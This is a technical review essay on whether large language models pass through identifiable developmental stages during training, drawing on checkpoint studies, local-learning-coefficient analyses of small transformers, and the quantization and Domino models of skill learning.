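# Whether large language models develop in identifiable stages

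## What a developmental stage is and what it would take to identify one

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers start with random values for its adjustable parameters, or weights, and change them little by little over billions or trillions of words to improve the predictions. Researchers have found that very small models go through a handful of recognisable stages during training. Whether models above a billion parameters do the same is an open question, partly because people mean several different things by "stage".

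### Loss, steps and checkpoints

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 3.0 if it was one in twenty. Training lowers the average loss over many positions. Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that an average combines things that may have little to do with each other. A model could learn parts of speech and word meanings at different times, and the average loss would not show which came first.

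A step is one update of the weights. In Pythia, a family of open models widely used in this research, a thousand steps cover about two billion tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps covers roughly 300 billion. The network is a transformer, a stack of layers that each contain several attention heads. These are small units that pull information from earlier tokens into the current position. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

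A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Nearly everything outsiders know about how a large model develops comes from comparing checkpoints, and they can only guess what happens between them. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes the usual compromise of saving often at the start, when behaviour changes quickly, and rarely later, because storing every iteration would cost too much. The Pythia checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follow the same pattern, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then thousands of steps apart.

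Plots of training usually have a logarithmic time axis, on which every tenfold increase in steps or tokens takes up the same width. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that this corrects for the loss and similar quantities changing more slowly as training goes on.

Plotting training steps on a log axis can make a steady change look late and rather sudden. Suppose a score rises at a constant rate throughout a Pythia run. It is 10% of the way up at step 14,300 and 90% of the way up at step 128,700, but on a log axis the climb between those steps takes up less than a fifth of the width, at the far right. The choice of axis can't explain every reported transition, though. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks word length, the number of correct and incorrect words,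 and vocabulary diversity in a small model, and reports a distinct transition point in linear time.

### Two pictures of a large model

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a transformer with about 3 million parameters into five stages, during which it learned word pairs, then common short phrases, then the machinery for copying from context. One view extends such findings from small transformers to large ones. On this view, a model ten thousand times larger also goes through a few ordered stages, each with its own character, and the boundaries between them are visible across the network. Hoogland and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the changes in larger models to be "more gradual", though still marked off by brief pauses, and they do not claim that the developments they found are universal.

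The other picture starts from how much a large model has to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, summarises the quantization model proposed by Michaud and colleagues (2023). They propose that predictive ability comes in discrete units, or skills. A model may acquire each skill abruptly, but it acquires them at different times because some skills are useful on far more of the training text than others. The total loss falls smoothly because it combines thousands of these jumps. If that is right, a large model is always in the middle of many transitions during training, and any boundary between stages would fall partway through some of them.

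The same training run can show both distinct stages and continuous change, depending on the level of description. In work by Tyler Chang and co-authors that Trott describes, the predictions of models with about 124 million parameters came to resemble plain token frequencies at around step 1,000, and then the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences, in that order. But each model learns many thousands of particular word pairs, generally the frequent ones sooner, so a plot of the individual pairs might show continuous learning even where the overall match to two-token statistics has a single well-defined peak. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues review, many attention heads drift gradually towards induction-like behaviour, and the sharp change appears only in their sum.

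The disagreement between the two views is therefore narrower than it seems. If a large model has stages in the strong sense, the boundaries found in the loss, the attention heads and test behaviour should fall at about the same points in training. If it has only a stream of overlapping transitions, each measure will give its own boundaries, and finer measures will give more of them.

A transition is a period in which one measured property of the model changes much faster than before and after it. Its width is the stretch of training, usually measured in log tokens, over which the change goes from 10% to 90% complete. A developmental stage is a stretch of training between two boundaries within which the model changes in one characteristic way. A component-local transition is confined to one attention head, layer or circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation). A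 whole-network stage has boundaries that appear at about the same time in most parts of the model and in most measures of it. A model can have any number of component-local transitions without having any whole-network stages.

### Four claims that often travel as one

A reported "phase transition" may be only a bend in one curve. Trott uses the term for a sudden change in some target behaviour. Barez and colleagues use it more loosely, for qualitative shifts that need not be simultaneous or discontinuous. It is better to check separately whether a measure changes sharply, whether several measures change together, whether the change recurs in other runs, and whether it comes from learning rather than the training recipe.

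Sharpness is the easiest of these to obtain, because the choice of measure can produce it. For example, a test might have ten-token answers and count an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises gradually from 0.70 to 0.95, its score on that test will rise from about 3% to about 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that reported jumps in ability arise in this way. Barez and colleagues accept this for some cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations.

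Agreement between measures is less likely to be an artefact, but it also needs careful interpretation. Internal and visible changes can happen at different times. In grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise, the circuit that generalises grows gradually long before test accuracy jumps. Even when two changes coincide, one may not depend on the other. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, Trott and a co-author found attention heads that began to attend to a disambiguating word ("marinated" before "lamb", say) just as the model began to separate the senses of ambiguous words. Disabling those heads at each checkpoint reduced performance but did not eliminate it, particularly in larger models, where other heads did overlapping work. Also, any two changes that fall between the same pair of checkpoints look simultaneous,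 even if they happened at different times.

A single training run can't show whether a stage recurs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that averaging over random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's starting weights and other chance elements of a run) treats the differences between seeds as noise, and that without systematic study of this variation nobody can tell a fundamental phenomenon from an implementation detail. Hoogland and colleagues trained their small language model with five different seeds. The first four stages appeared every time, while the fifth split into further stages in three of the five runs, so the first four boundaries look reliable and any later ones look doubtful. This check is mostly missing for large models, since developers rarely train one several times just to compare the runs. The nearest substitute is comparing model families, which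 differ in much more than the seed.

That leaves the recipe. Developers change things during training on a schedule: they raise the learning rate (the size of each update) over a warmup period and lower it later, and they switch to different data. The largest jumps in a run can come from such scheduled changes. The model card for LLM360's *K2-V2*, an open model with 70 billion parameters, gives scores at the end of pretraining and of each of four "midtraining" stages on reasoning-oriented data. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the score goes from 41.1 to 94.7 between the end of the second midtraining stage and the end of the third. On the AIME 2025 competition it goes from 25.1 to 53.2 over the same interval. Several measures rise together here, and a second run with the same recipe would very likely repeat the rise, yet nobody should take it for a stage of development. (The card gives no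 scores within a stage, so how fast the change went is unknown.)

Developers also call these parts of the recipe "stages", which can cause confusion. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, refers to pretraining as stage 1 and midtraining as stage 2. Those boundaries are known in advance, so finding them again in the checkpoints helps show how sensitive a method is but doesn't show whether models develop in stages.

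### What "identifiable" requires

Stages are identifiable if someone can recover them from the available data. Independent runs and independent measures must show the same number of boundaries, in the same order and at roughly the same positions. A description without stages must also fit the data worse than one with stages.

People tend not to compare a description with stages to one without them. Statistical methods for finding change points, the times at which the behaviour of a series changes, can detect them even in a curve that bends smoothly. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* interprets each detected change point as a "qualitative transition" in the model's ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. That may be true, but detection alone doesn't establish it. The data first need to be compared with a smooth curve that has the same amount of noise.

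It also matters whether a stage boundary stays in place when the analyst's choices change. Hoogland and colleagues place their boundaries at plateaus of the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a trained model. They acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for what counts as flat, and whether they take the slope against time or log time. The slope against log t equals t times the slope against t, so both are zero at the same points, and a true peak or trough in a given curve stays where it is on either axis. But where the curve only slows down, its slope may fall within the tolerance on one axis and outside it on the other.

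Whether a stage can be identified depends on both the data and the method. A model could have stages that no existing set of checkpoints can reveal. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that most transitions are too small to visibly change the total loss, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that no transitions occurred.

### Change along a run and change across sizes

The word "emergence" is used both for changes during a model's training and for differences between models of different scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes A(t) for a model's test ability after t training steps, and treats scale as another axis. Combining the two gives A(N, t), where N is the number of parameters. A developmental stage concerns how A changes as t grows while N stays fixed. The best-known work on emergent abilities, by Wei and colleagues (2022), instead compared models of increasing scale.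 A jump in ability between sizes does not show that any one model improved abruptly during training, because each may have improved smoothly, with the larger ones getting further.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows change during training and change with model size in one experiment. It follows four OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on a task of comparing two entities. All four first rely on a shortcut based on frequency and then on one based on position. The 1B and 7B models never move beyond the position shortcut. The 13B model switches to the correct algorithm at around 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model does so at about 400 billion. The two larger models therefore each go through a transition during training, and across finished models there is a threshold between 7B and 13B. On this task a finished 7B model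 resembles a 13B model from before the trillion-token mark, which makes the two kinds of change easy to confuse. The frequency shortcut appears only in the earliest checkpoint of each model, so we can't tell from these checkpoints when it began.

### Which models outsiders can study

Work on this question depends on developers publishing intermediate checkpoints. Pythia models have up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 comes in the four sizes just mentioned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds OLMo 3 and the LLM360 project's Amber and Crystal, all at 7B.

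A few larger models have public checkpoints from during training. LLM360's *K2*, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, was released with its checkpoints. K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens of pretraining, has several from pretraining and from each midtraining stage. dots.llm1, which rednote-hilab released in 2025, has 142 billion parameters in total and a checkpoint for every trillion training tokens, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its parameters for any one token. The newer K2 Horizon family may extend the range further. Its 7B model already has checkpoints, according to *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, while the cards for the 32B model (MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*), the 36B model (IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*) and the 375B model (*K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*) list them only as forthcoming.

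Besides size, the spacing between checkpoints limits what researchers can identify. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a spacing of about 4 billion tokens for OLMo 3 7B and about 210 billion for Apertus-8B, another open model. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads formed at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first studied their formation. If Apertus kept to a similar schedule, its induction heads formed long before its first public checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* samples its models about every 20 billion tokens, which is fine for slow changes in ability but too coarse for anything that early. Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints are therefore still valuable, although the models are old and small by current standards.

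Outsiders cannot examine the training of closed frontier models. *Towards Fully Transparent Open-Source LLMs*, which introduced LLM360 when LLaMA and Falcon were new, criticized most open releases for including only the final weights or the code to run them. Developers of closed models withhold even the final weights, so any claim about stages in those systems is an extrapolation from open models unless it comes from the developers themselves.

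## The stages found in small transformers

The standard example of developmental stages in a language model comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies a transformer with 3,355,016 parameters that takes about six hours to train on one GPU. It has two attention layers of eight heads each, without the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers place between them. The model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, or about every million tokens, whereas Pythia's closest checkpoints are 2 million tokens apart. They also kept the learning rate constant, so none of the stage boundaries they found can come from the end of a warmup or the start of a decay.

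### The local learning coefficient

Their method starts from the fact that people can change many of a network's weights, at least slightly, without changing its loss. They call this degeneracy, and they measure it with the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Take a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Together these fill some volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which does not affect λ.)

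A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this works. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ is 1. If w₂ has no effect and the loss is w₁², the points form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, which is very flat in the w₂ direction but not completely flat, the area is proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ is 3/4. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold, the strip 10-fold and the third region about 32-fold.

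More generally, each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. Hoogland and colleagues therefore also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, roughly a count of the weights the model is using. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real network, so the team estimates it by sampling weights near each checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

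### Why a more complex solution might take over late

The link between the LLC and stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with this kind of degeneracy. It concerns Bayesian inference, which does not follow one path of updates through the weights. It spreads probability over all possible weights and revises that distribution, the posterior, as data arrive. Watanabe showed that after n samples the posterior concentrates on whichever solution has the lowest free energy, which is approximately

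n × loss + λ × log n

The loss term grows much faster than the complexity term. A simple solution with a mediocre loss can therefore be preferred at first, until a more complex one with a lower loss replaces it.

For example, suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its LLC is 20 higher. After 5,000 samples, B has an advantage of 50 on the loss term and a complexity penalty of about 170, so the posterior favours A. The two terms are equal at about 19,800 samples, and by 100,000 samples B's advantage is 1,000 and its penalty only 230. The changeover is fast because the posterior odds depend exponentially on the difference. The odds favour A by more than 1,000 to 1 at 19,000 samples, and B by more than 1,000 to 1 at 20,600, after only 8% more data. The theory therefore predicts long periods at one solution with quick moves between solutions, at least if the smaller terms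 that the formula leaves out don't matter.

### Dividing a run at its plateaus

If training resembles this process, the LLC should change while the model moves from one solution to the next and plateau while it stays near one. Hoogland and colleagues therefore place the boundaries between stages at the plateaus, so that each stage is a period of movement between two of them.

To find the boundaries between stages, they estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints and fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve that allows for noise in the estimates. They then look for places where the slope of that curve against the logarithm of the step number is zero. Where the LLC only pauses and then continues in the same direction, they accept a boundary if the size of the slope is smaller than at neighbouring checkpoints and below a chosen threshold. The procedure is automatic once they have fixed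 the settings.

The division they obtained has five stages. The token counts here follow from their batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Stage | Last step | Tokens by then | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 900 | 92 million | −2.33 | +26.4 | Word pairs |
| 2 | 6,500 | 670 million | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short sequences (n-grams), use of position |
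| 3 | 8,500 | 870 million | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 17,000 | 1.7 billion | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 5 | 50,000 | 5.1 billion | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

The sign in the LLC column changes at steps 6,500 and 8,500, where the LLC reaches a peak and then a trough, so these two boundaries are more secure than those at 900 and 17,000. The LLC rises on both sides of the latter two, so they depend on the threshold and need support from evidence other than the LLC curve.

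### What changed inside the model

The evidence for the boundary at step 900 is good. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training text and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The match was closest around step 900, when the model's score was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value (in the same units as the loss). They also set the model's positional embedding, the learned weights that encode each token's position in the text, to zero. This made practically no difference until about step 900, after which it did more and more damage. From the same point, the model improved rapidly on common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the fragments that make up "Linux" and "Python".

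During stages 3 and 4, the model develops two kinds of attention head that together let it copy from context. In the first layer, two previous-token heads learn to attend to the token just before the current one. In the second layer, two induction heads use that information to find what to copy. Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds on sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. Previous-token attention rose through stages 3 and 4, and the induction heads appeared in stage 4. In that stage, the model's loss on the 500th token of a text also fell relative to its loss on the 50th, so it was making more use of the earlier text.

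The induction circuit, however, forms over parts of three stages. During stage 2, the second-layer heads begin to read from the parts of the model's internal state that the relevant first-layer heads write to, although neither the outputs nor the attention patterns show any measurable sign of induction yet. The previous-token heads, which give stage 3 its name in the table, keep strengthening after that stage ends. A researcher who tracked only this circuit would probably divide the training run differently.

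Stage 5 is a bigger problem for making a complete list of stages. It takes up two thirds of the run, and the loss falls by 0.34, nearly as much as in the induction-head stage. Yet Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in anything they measured. They say their measures may have missed something. The model may also have been learning many small things at overlapping times, in which case "stage 5" is just a name for everything after the last visible pause. If the training of large models resembles this part of the run more than the first 17,000 steps, describing it in stages will not be very useful.

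### Seeds, depth, and a different task

All five random seeds produced the first four stages, and the seeds varied both the starting weights and the order of the batches. Some of those runs also showed extra late stages, but these are weak evidence because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training.

A one-layer version of the model gives a more mixed result. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, its predictions matched word-pair frequencies most closely, its positional embedding began to matter, and its short-sequence scores began to jump. This is good evidence that a real change happens there. But step 900 is the first boundary in the two-layer model's LLC curve and the second in the one-layer model's. The one-layer model's earlier boundary is at about step 400 and is followed by a fall in the LLC that Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate closely.

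They also applied the method to a transformer with about 52,000 parameters on an artificial task. Each sequence held up to eight examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to infer the rule well enough to predict the next output. The LLC curve again gave five stages, and did so with every seed:

- Up to step 1,000, the model learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best guess without them. The LLC rose by 21.4.
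- Up to step 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose by 149.
- Up to step 126,000 and then step 320,000, it improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1.
- Up to step 500,000, nothing identifiable changed, and the LLC rose by 3.56.

The last rise is smaller than the 4.2 by which repeated LLC estimates for this model typically differ. The learning rate in this run peaked at step 250,000, but no boundary lies near that step. Both models also began with the best prediction available without earlier context. For text, this prediction is based on word-pair frequencies, and for the regression task it is zero. This is a modest parallel between two quite different tasks.

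Finer measurements of the regression model also suggest that some stages contain smaller ones. Early in the second stage, the model got better at using the first few examples but temporarily worse at using later ones. Its performance on extreme inputs hints at substages in the second and third stages. This is roughly what one would expect if the five stages coarsely summarized a larger number of changes.

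Hoogland and colleagues then compared the LLC with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is a more familiar way to describe the loss landscape. They tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue in the regression model, and these missed three of the four boundaries. Their explanation is that both statistics mainly reflect the most sharply curved directions and are little affected by the flat ones. In the two-weight example, w₂⁴ and a completely unused w₂ both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum, so the Hessian cannot distinguish them, while the LLC can.

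This is a good reason to prefer the LLC. It doesn't remove the worry, however, that the boundaries belong to one measure of the landscape and not to the network as a whole. The changes in behaviour and attention are better evidence on that point, since they don't depend on the LLC at all. (There is no equivalent Hessian comparison for the language model.)

Hoogland and colleagues cut GPT-2's vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000 to keep their language model small. With fewer distinct tokens, each pair appears more often, and they suspect that this contributed to the plateau that marks the end of stage 1. Many large models have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more, so they could go through a word-pair stage with a much fainter plateau.

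### How much the theory explains

Language models are trained by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Gradient descent follows a single path from the initial weights, and it can stay near a poor solution just because the way out is slow. The main evidence that the analogy with Bayesian inference holds comes from work by Chen and colleagues (2023) on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Under both methods, the autoencoders switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did. Theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates are stable anyway, and why is an open question.

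Stage 3 of the language model, in which both the loss and the LLC fell, is harder to explain. According to the free-energy formula, a solution that is both simpler and more accurate has lower free energy at every n, so the posterior should never have concentrated on the worse one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that current theories of development do not account for such stages. In the regression model, where the LLC falls much further, they suspect that some weights collapsed to zero and made others irrelevant. For the language model, they suggest only that the heads may be interacting in some way.

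An earlier version of their paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The later title replaces "Drives" with "and", and they now leave establishing a causal connection to future work, which seems right given the evidence. The plateau method can still be useful as a description even if the Bayesian explanation is wrong, as long as independent measures keep changing at the boundaries it finds.

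Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested the trade-off more directly, on a task where they knew the competing solutions in advance. Each sequence again contained examples of a hidden linear rule, but now the rule came from a fixed set of M rules. A transformer can solve this with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples and also works for new rules. Or it can memorise the M rules and work out which one fits the examples. Memorising always gives the lower loss on the training distribution, but as M grows, its advantage shrinks and the memorising solution becomes more complex.

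The formula then suggests three outcomes. With few rules, the model should go straight to memorising. With an intermediate number, it should approach ridge regression first and memorise later. With many, it should reach ridge regression and stay there for a very long time. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters and saw all three patterns. For M between 16 and 128, error on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the models specialised. From M = 362 upwards, the models ended near ridge regression. Models with 182 or 256 rules finished in between. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC of the memorising solution from finished models. It rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where models began to approach ridge regression before memorising.

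The same network may or may not go through a ridge-regression stage, depending on how varied its training data are. With 6 or 8 rules the detour is only partial, and it becomes more pronounced as M grows. This gradual change is between separate runs, so it does not show that any one model switched gradually. Two results fit the theory less well. The LLC of the memorising solution stopped rising above M = 32, when it should have kept growing. The models with the most rules also never left ridge regression, although on the Bayesian account memorising should always be favoured in the end. The possible reasons Carroll and colleagues list include limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

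### Two systems with predictable steps

Deep linear networks give the cleanest mathematical example of stepwise learning. Their layers only multiply by matrices, so the whole network amounts to one matrix, but the layers still affect each other's learning. Theory shows that such networks pick up the structure of their data one component at a time, as Hoogland and colleagues note, citing Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019). Each component is a pattern linking inputs to outputs, with some strength s. In a two-layer network with small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the amount a that the network has learned of a pattern grows at the rate

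da/dt = 2a(s − a)

in suitable units of time. While a is tiny, growth is slow because it is proportional to a. Then it takes off, and it levels out as a approaches s.

The steps look more distinct when the patterns differ more in strength. Suppose every pattern starts at a = 0.0001. A pattern of strength 1 goes from 10% to 90% learned between times 3.5 and 5.7, and one of strength 0.25 does so between 11.3 and 20.0. The long pause between them makes the two steps easy to see. But a pattern of strength 0.9 goes from 10% to 90% between 3.8 and 6.3, which overlaps almost entirely with the rise of the strongest pattern. Each of these two patterns still follows an S-shaped curve, but their sum looks like a single step.

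Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found predictable steps in a task closer to language. The training text came from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. At each level, a symbol expands into two or three symbols of the level below, producing a string of 8 to 27 tokens. The transformer had to predict the last token. Because Parley drew the rules at random and made all rules of the same type equally likely, Parley could calculate the lowest loss possible for a model that knows only part of the grammar.

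If, for instance, the model uses only the two tokens before the missing one, it can't determine whether the last group has two or three members, and its loss should level off at about 1.21. Once it can recognise a group of three, only two of the eight possible tokens fit on average, and the loss should fall to about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2). Learning the higher levels lowers the loss further. The measured loss had plateaus close to the calculated values. Parley also trained simple classifiers to read the grammar's hidden symbols from the model's internal activations, and at each stage the classifiers could recover the symbol needed to reach the new loss level.

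This is stronger evidence for stages than a boundary found first and interpreted afterwards, because the statistics of the data fix the height of each plateau in advance. But it comes from only one setting of the grammar, and how much data each stage needs is still unknown. Parley also took the checkpoints for the classifiers from within the stages, at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152, so the classifiers show what the model had learned at each plateau but not how abruptly it learned it.

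The grammar is also built so that its levels differ widely in how strongly they correlate with the last token, while rules of the same type within a level are equally common. English has common and rare constructions at every level, so a model trained on it would presumably learn some common high-level patterns before many rare low-level ones. That overlap could make the plateaus much less distinct than they are here.

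## How many separate transitions can add up to smooth change

Parley's grammar had only three levels, which differed widely in usefulness. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the shape of the loss curve for the opposite case, in which there are thousands of skills and their usefulness tapers off without any large gaps.

### The quantization model

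Besides treating each skill as all-or-nothing, the model assumes that training picks skills up in order of how much they reduce the loss, and that the frequencies with which text calls for them follow a power law. If the most common skill is number 1, the share of tokens that need skill k is

p_k = k^−(1+a) / ζ(1+a)

Here a is a positive number, and dividing by ζ(1+a), the sum of k^−(1+a) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version each token needs exactly one skill, and learning that skill always lowers the loss on the token by the same amount, say 1. After n skills, the loss that training could still remove is the share of tokens whose skill is missing:

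excess loss = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^−a / (a × ζ(1+a))

To get a curve over training, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k, because a skill that few tokens need gets a weaker push from each update. If skill 1 takes one unit of time, skill k arrives at time k^(1+a). By time t the network has t^(1/(1+a)) skills, so

excess loss ∝ t^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 0.5 the exponent is −1/3, and the excess loss halves whenever training gets eight times longer.

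| Skill | Share of tokens that need it | Time learned | Excess loss afterwards | Drop, as a share of the excess loss just before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 1 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 32 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 31,600 | 0.024 | 0.05% |

Each skill adds a step, but after the first few, the steps are too small to see in the total. They also get closer together relative to the amount of training so far. Skill 2 arrives after 2.8 times as much training as skill 1, while skill 101 needs only 1.5% more than skill 100. Real transitions also take time. If each one takes a doubling of training time to go from 10% to 90%, about 5 skills are partway through when skill 10 is at its midpoint, and about 47 when skill 100 is.

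The quantization model gives a few distinct transitions early on, then change that looks smooth because the later transitions blend together. The small language model studied by Hoogland and colleagues developed in roughly this way, with a long, unexplained fifth stage, but the resemblance is only weak evidence for the quantization model.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data built to fit its assumptions. Each input named one of 500 tasks and supplied 100 random bits. The network had to tell whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1 (a "parity" problem), and each task used a different three. Task frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, and the average over all tasks fell smoothly. But learning time grew as p^−0.81, where p is the task's frequency, so a task 100 times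 rarer took about 42 times as long to learn instead of the predicted 100. The average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45, whereas the formula gives 0.29.

### Looking for the skills in a language model

Ordinary text isn't labeled by task, so Michaud and colleagues tried to infer the tasks from gradients. The gradient for a token shows how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each weight. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The team used a Pythia model with 19 million non-embedding parameters and selected 10,000 tokens from the Pile. They chose only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90%, and left out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. They then computed a gradient for each token and grouped the tokens by the angles between their gradients.

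Many of the 400 clusters made sense. One contained continuations of numerical sequences, which follow the same rule even though the predicted tokens differ. Most clusters involved a single token, usually predicted for a consistent reason. In TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve choosing a noun that had appeared earlier in the story.

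If cluster sizes reflect how often each skill is needed to predict text, they should follow a power law too. The loss of the first six Pythia models fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083. In the quantization model this exponent equals a, provided each skill takes up the same number of weights, so the size of the k-th largest cluster should fall as k^−(1 + a), or k^−1.083. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the agreement very rough. Even that may be too strong, because the same procedure returned about −1.1 on the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4. That error of about 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap between the predicted and measured slopes, so the procedure can't confirm that they match this closely.

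The fit over the course of training is no better. With a = 0.083, the loss should fall with an exponent of about 0.077 in training steps, but the measured exponents for the Pythia models were between 0.037 and 0.06. The learning-rate schedule could also affect these values.

The clusters also come from an already trained model, so they can't show when the model learned each skill or how suddenly. To look for jumps, Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on single tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They attribute this to most tokens depending on more than one skill. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any smooth improvement. They concede that a smooth underlying process could explain the results more simply, and that the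 sharp drops might be noise.

### Skills in sequence and skills that build on each other

The rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k ignores the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with the Adam optimizer on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. Under the rule, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. It began to improve quickly only when the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

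Their explanation starts with a simpler optimizer, sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by a fixed amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. While the common task still has a large gradient, it determines nearly all of the signs, and the rare task makes almost no progress. Once the common task's gradient is close to zero, the rare task gets full-sized updates, however small its own gradient is. Under plain gradient descent, the common task doesn't hold back the rare one in this way, and the rare one takes about 1/p times as long to learn. Adam, which most language models use, falls between the two.

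The Domino model of Liu and colleagues is the extreme case of this. The network learns skills strictly one at a time and spends the same time on each, so with the same units as before, skills 1, 10 and 100 finish at times 1, 10 and 100. The excess loss then falls as t^−a, or t^−1/2 in the example. The quantization model predicts the same order but different timing, because its network works on all skills in parallel and finishes the rare ones later.

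Skills are learned in strict sequence only if each is far more common than the next, and under a power law this is guaranteed only near the top of the list, if at all. In the Resource model, a less extreme version by the same team, learning overlaps more further down the list. At any given moment, u^(1/p) is the same for all skills, where u is the unlearned fraction of a skill and p is its frequency. When one skill is 90% learned, a skill with half its frequency is 68% learned, and a skill with a tenth of its frequency is 21% learned. Skills 100 and 101 in the earlier example would be learned at almost the same time. In the team's simulations, too, the Domino effect held for the first few skills and for steep power laws, while other skills had smoother learning curves.

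Published scaling laws don't settle which model is more accurate. The quantization model implies that loss falls more slowly with training than with model size, while the Domino model implies equal exponents for the two. According to Liu and colleagues, the Chinchilla study, which analyzed how to balance model size against data, originally reported exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for training, but a later refit of its data gave 0.34 and 0.37. On the 500-task parity problem, the exponents for the best Adam settings tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

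Both of these models treat skills as independent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, allow one skill to build on another. They define a skill's priority as its demand (the share of examples that need it) divided by its conditional complexity (how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do). For example, learning to compute x⁸ directly may be much harder than learning to square a number and do so three times in a row. The network cannot learn some skills until it has learned their prerequisites.

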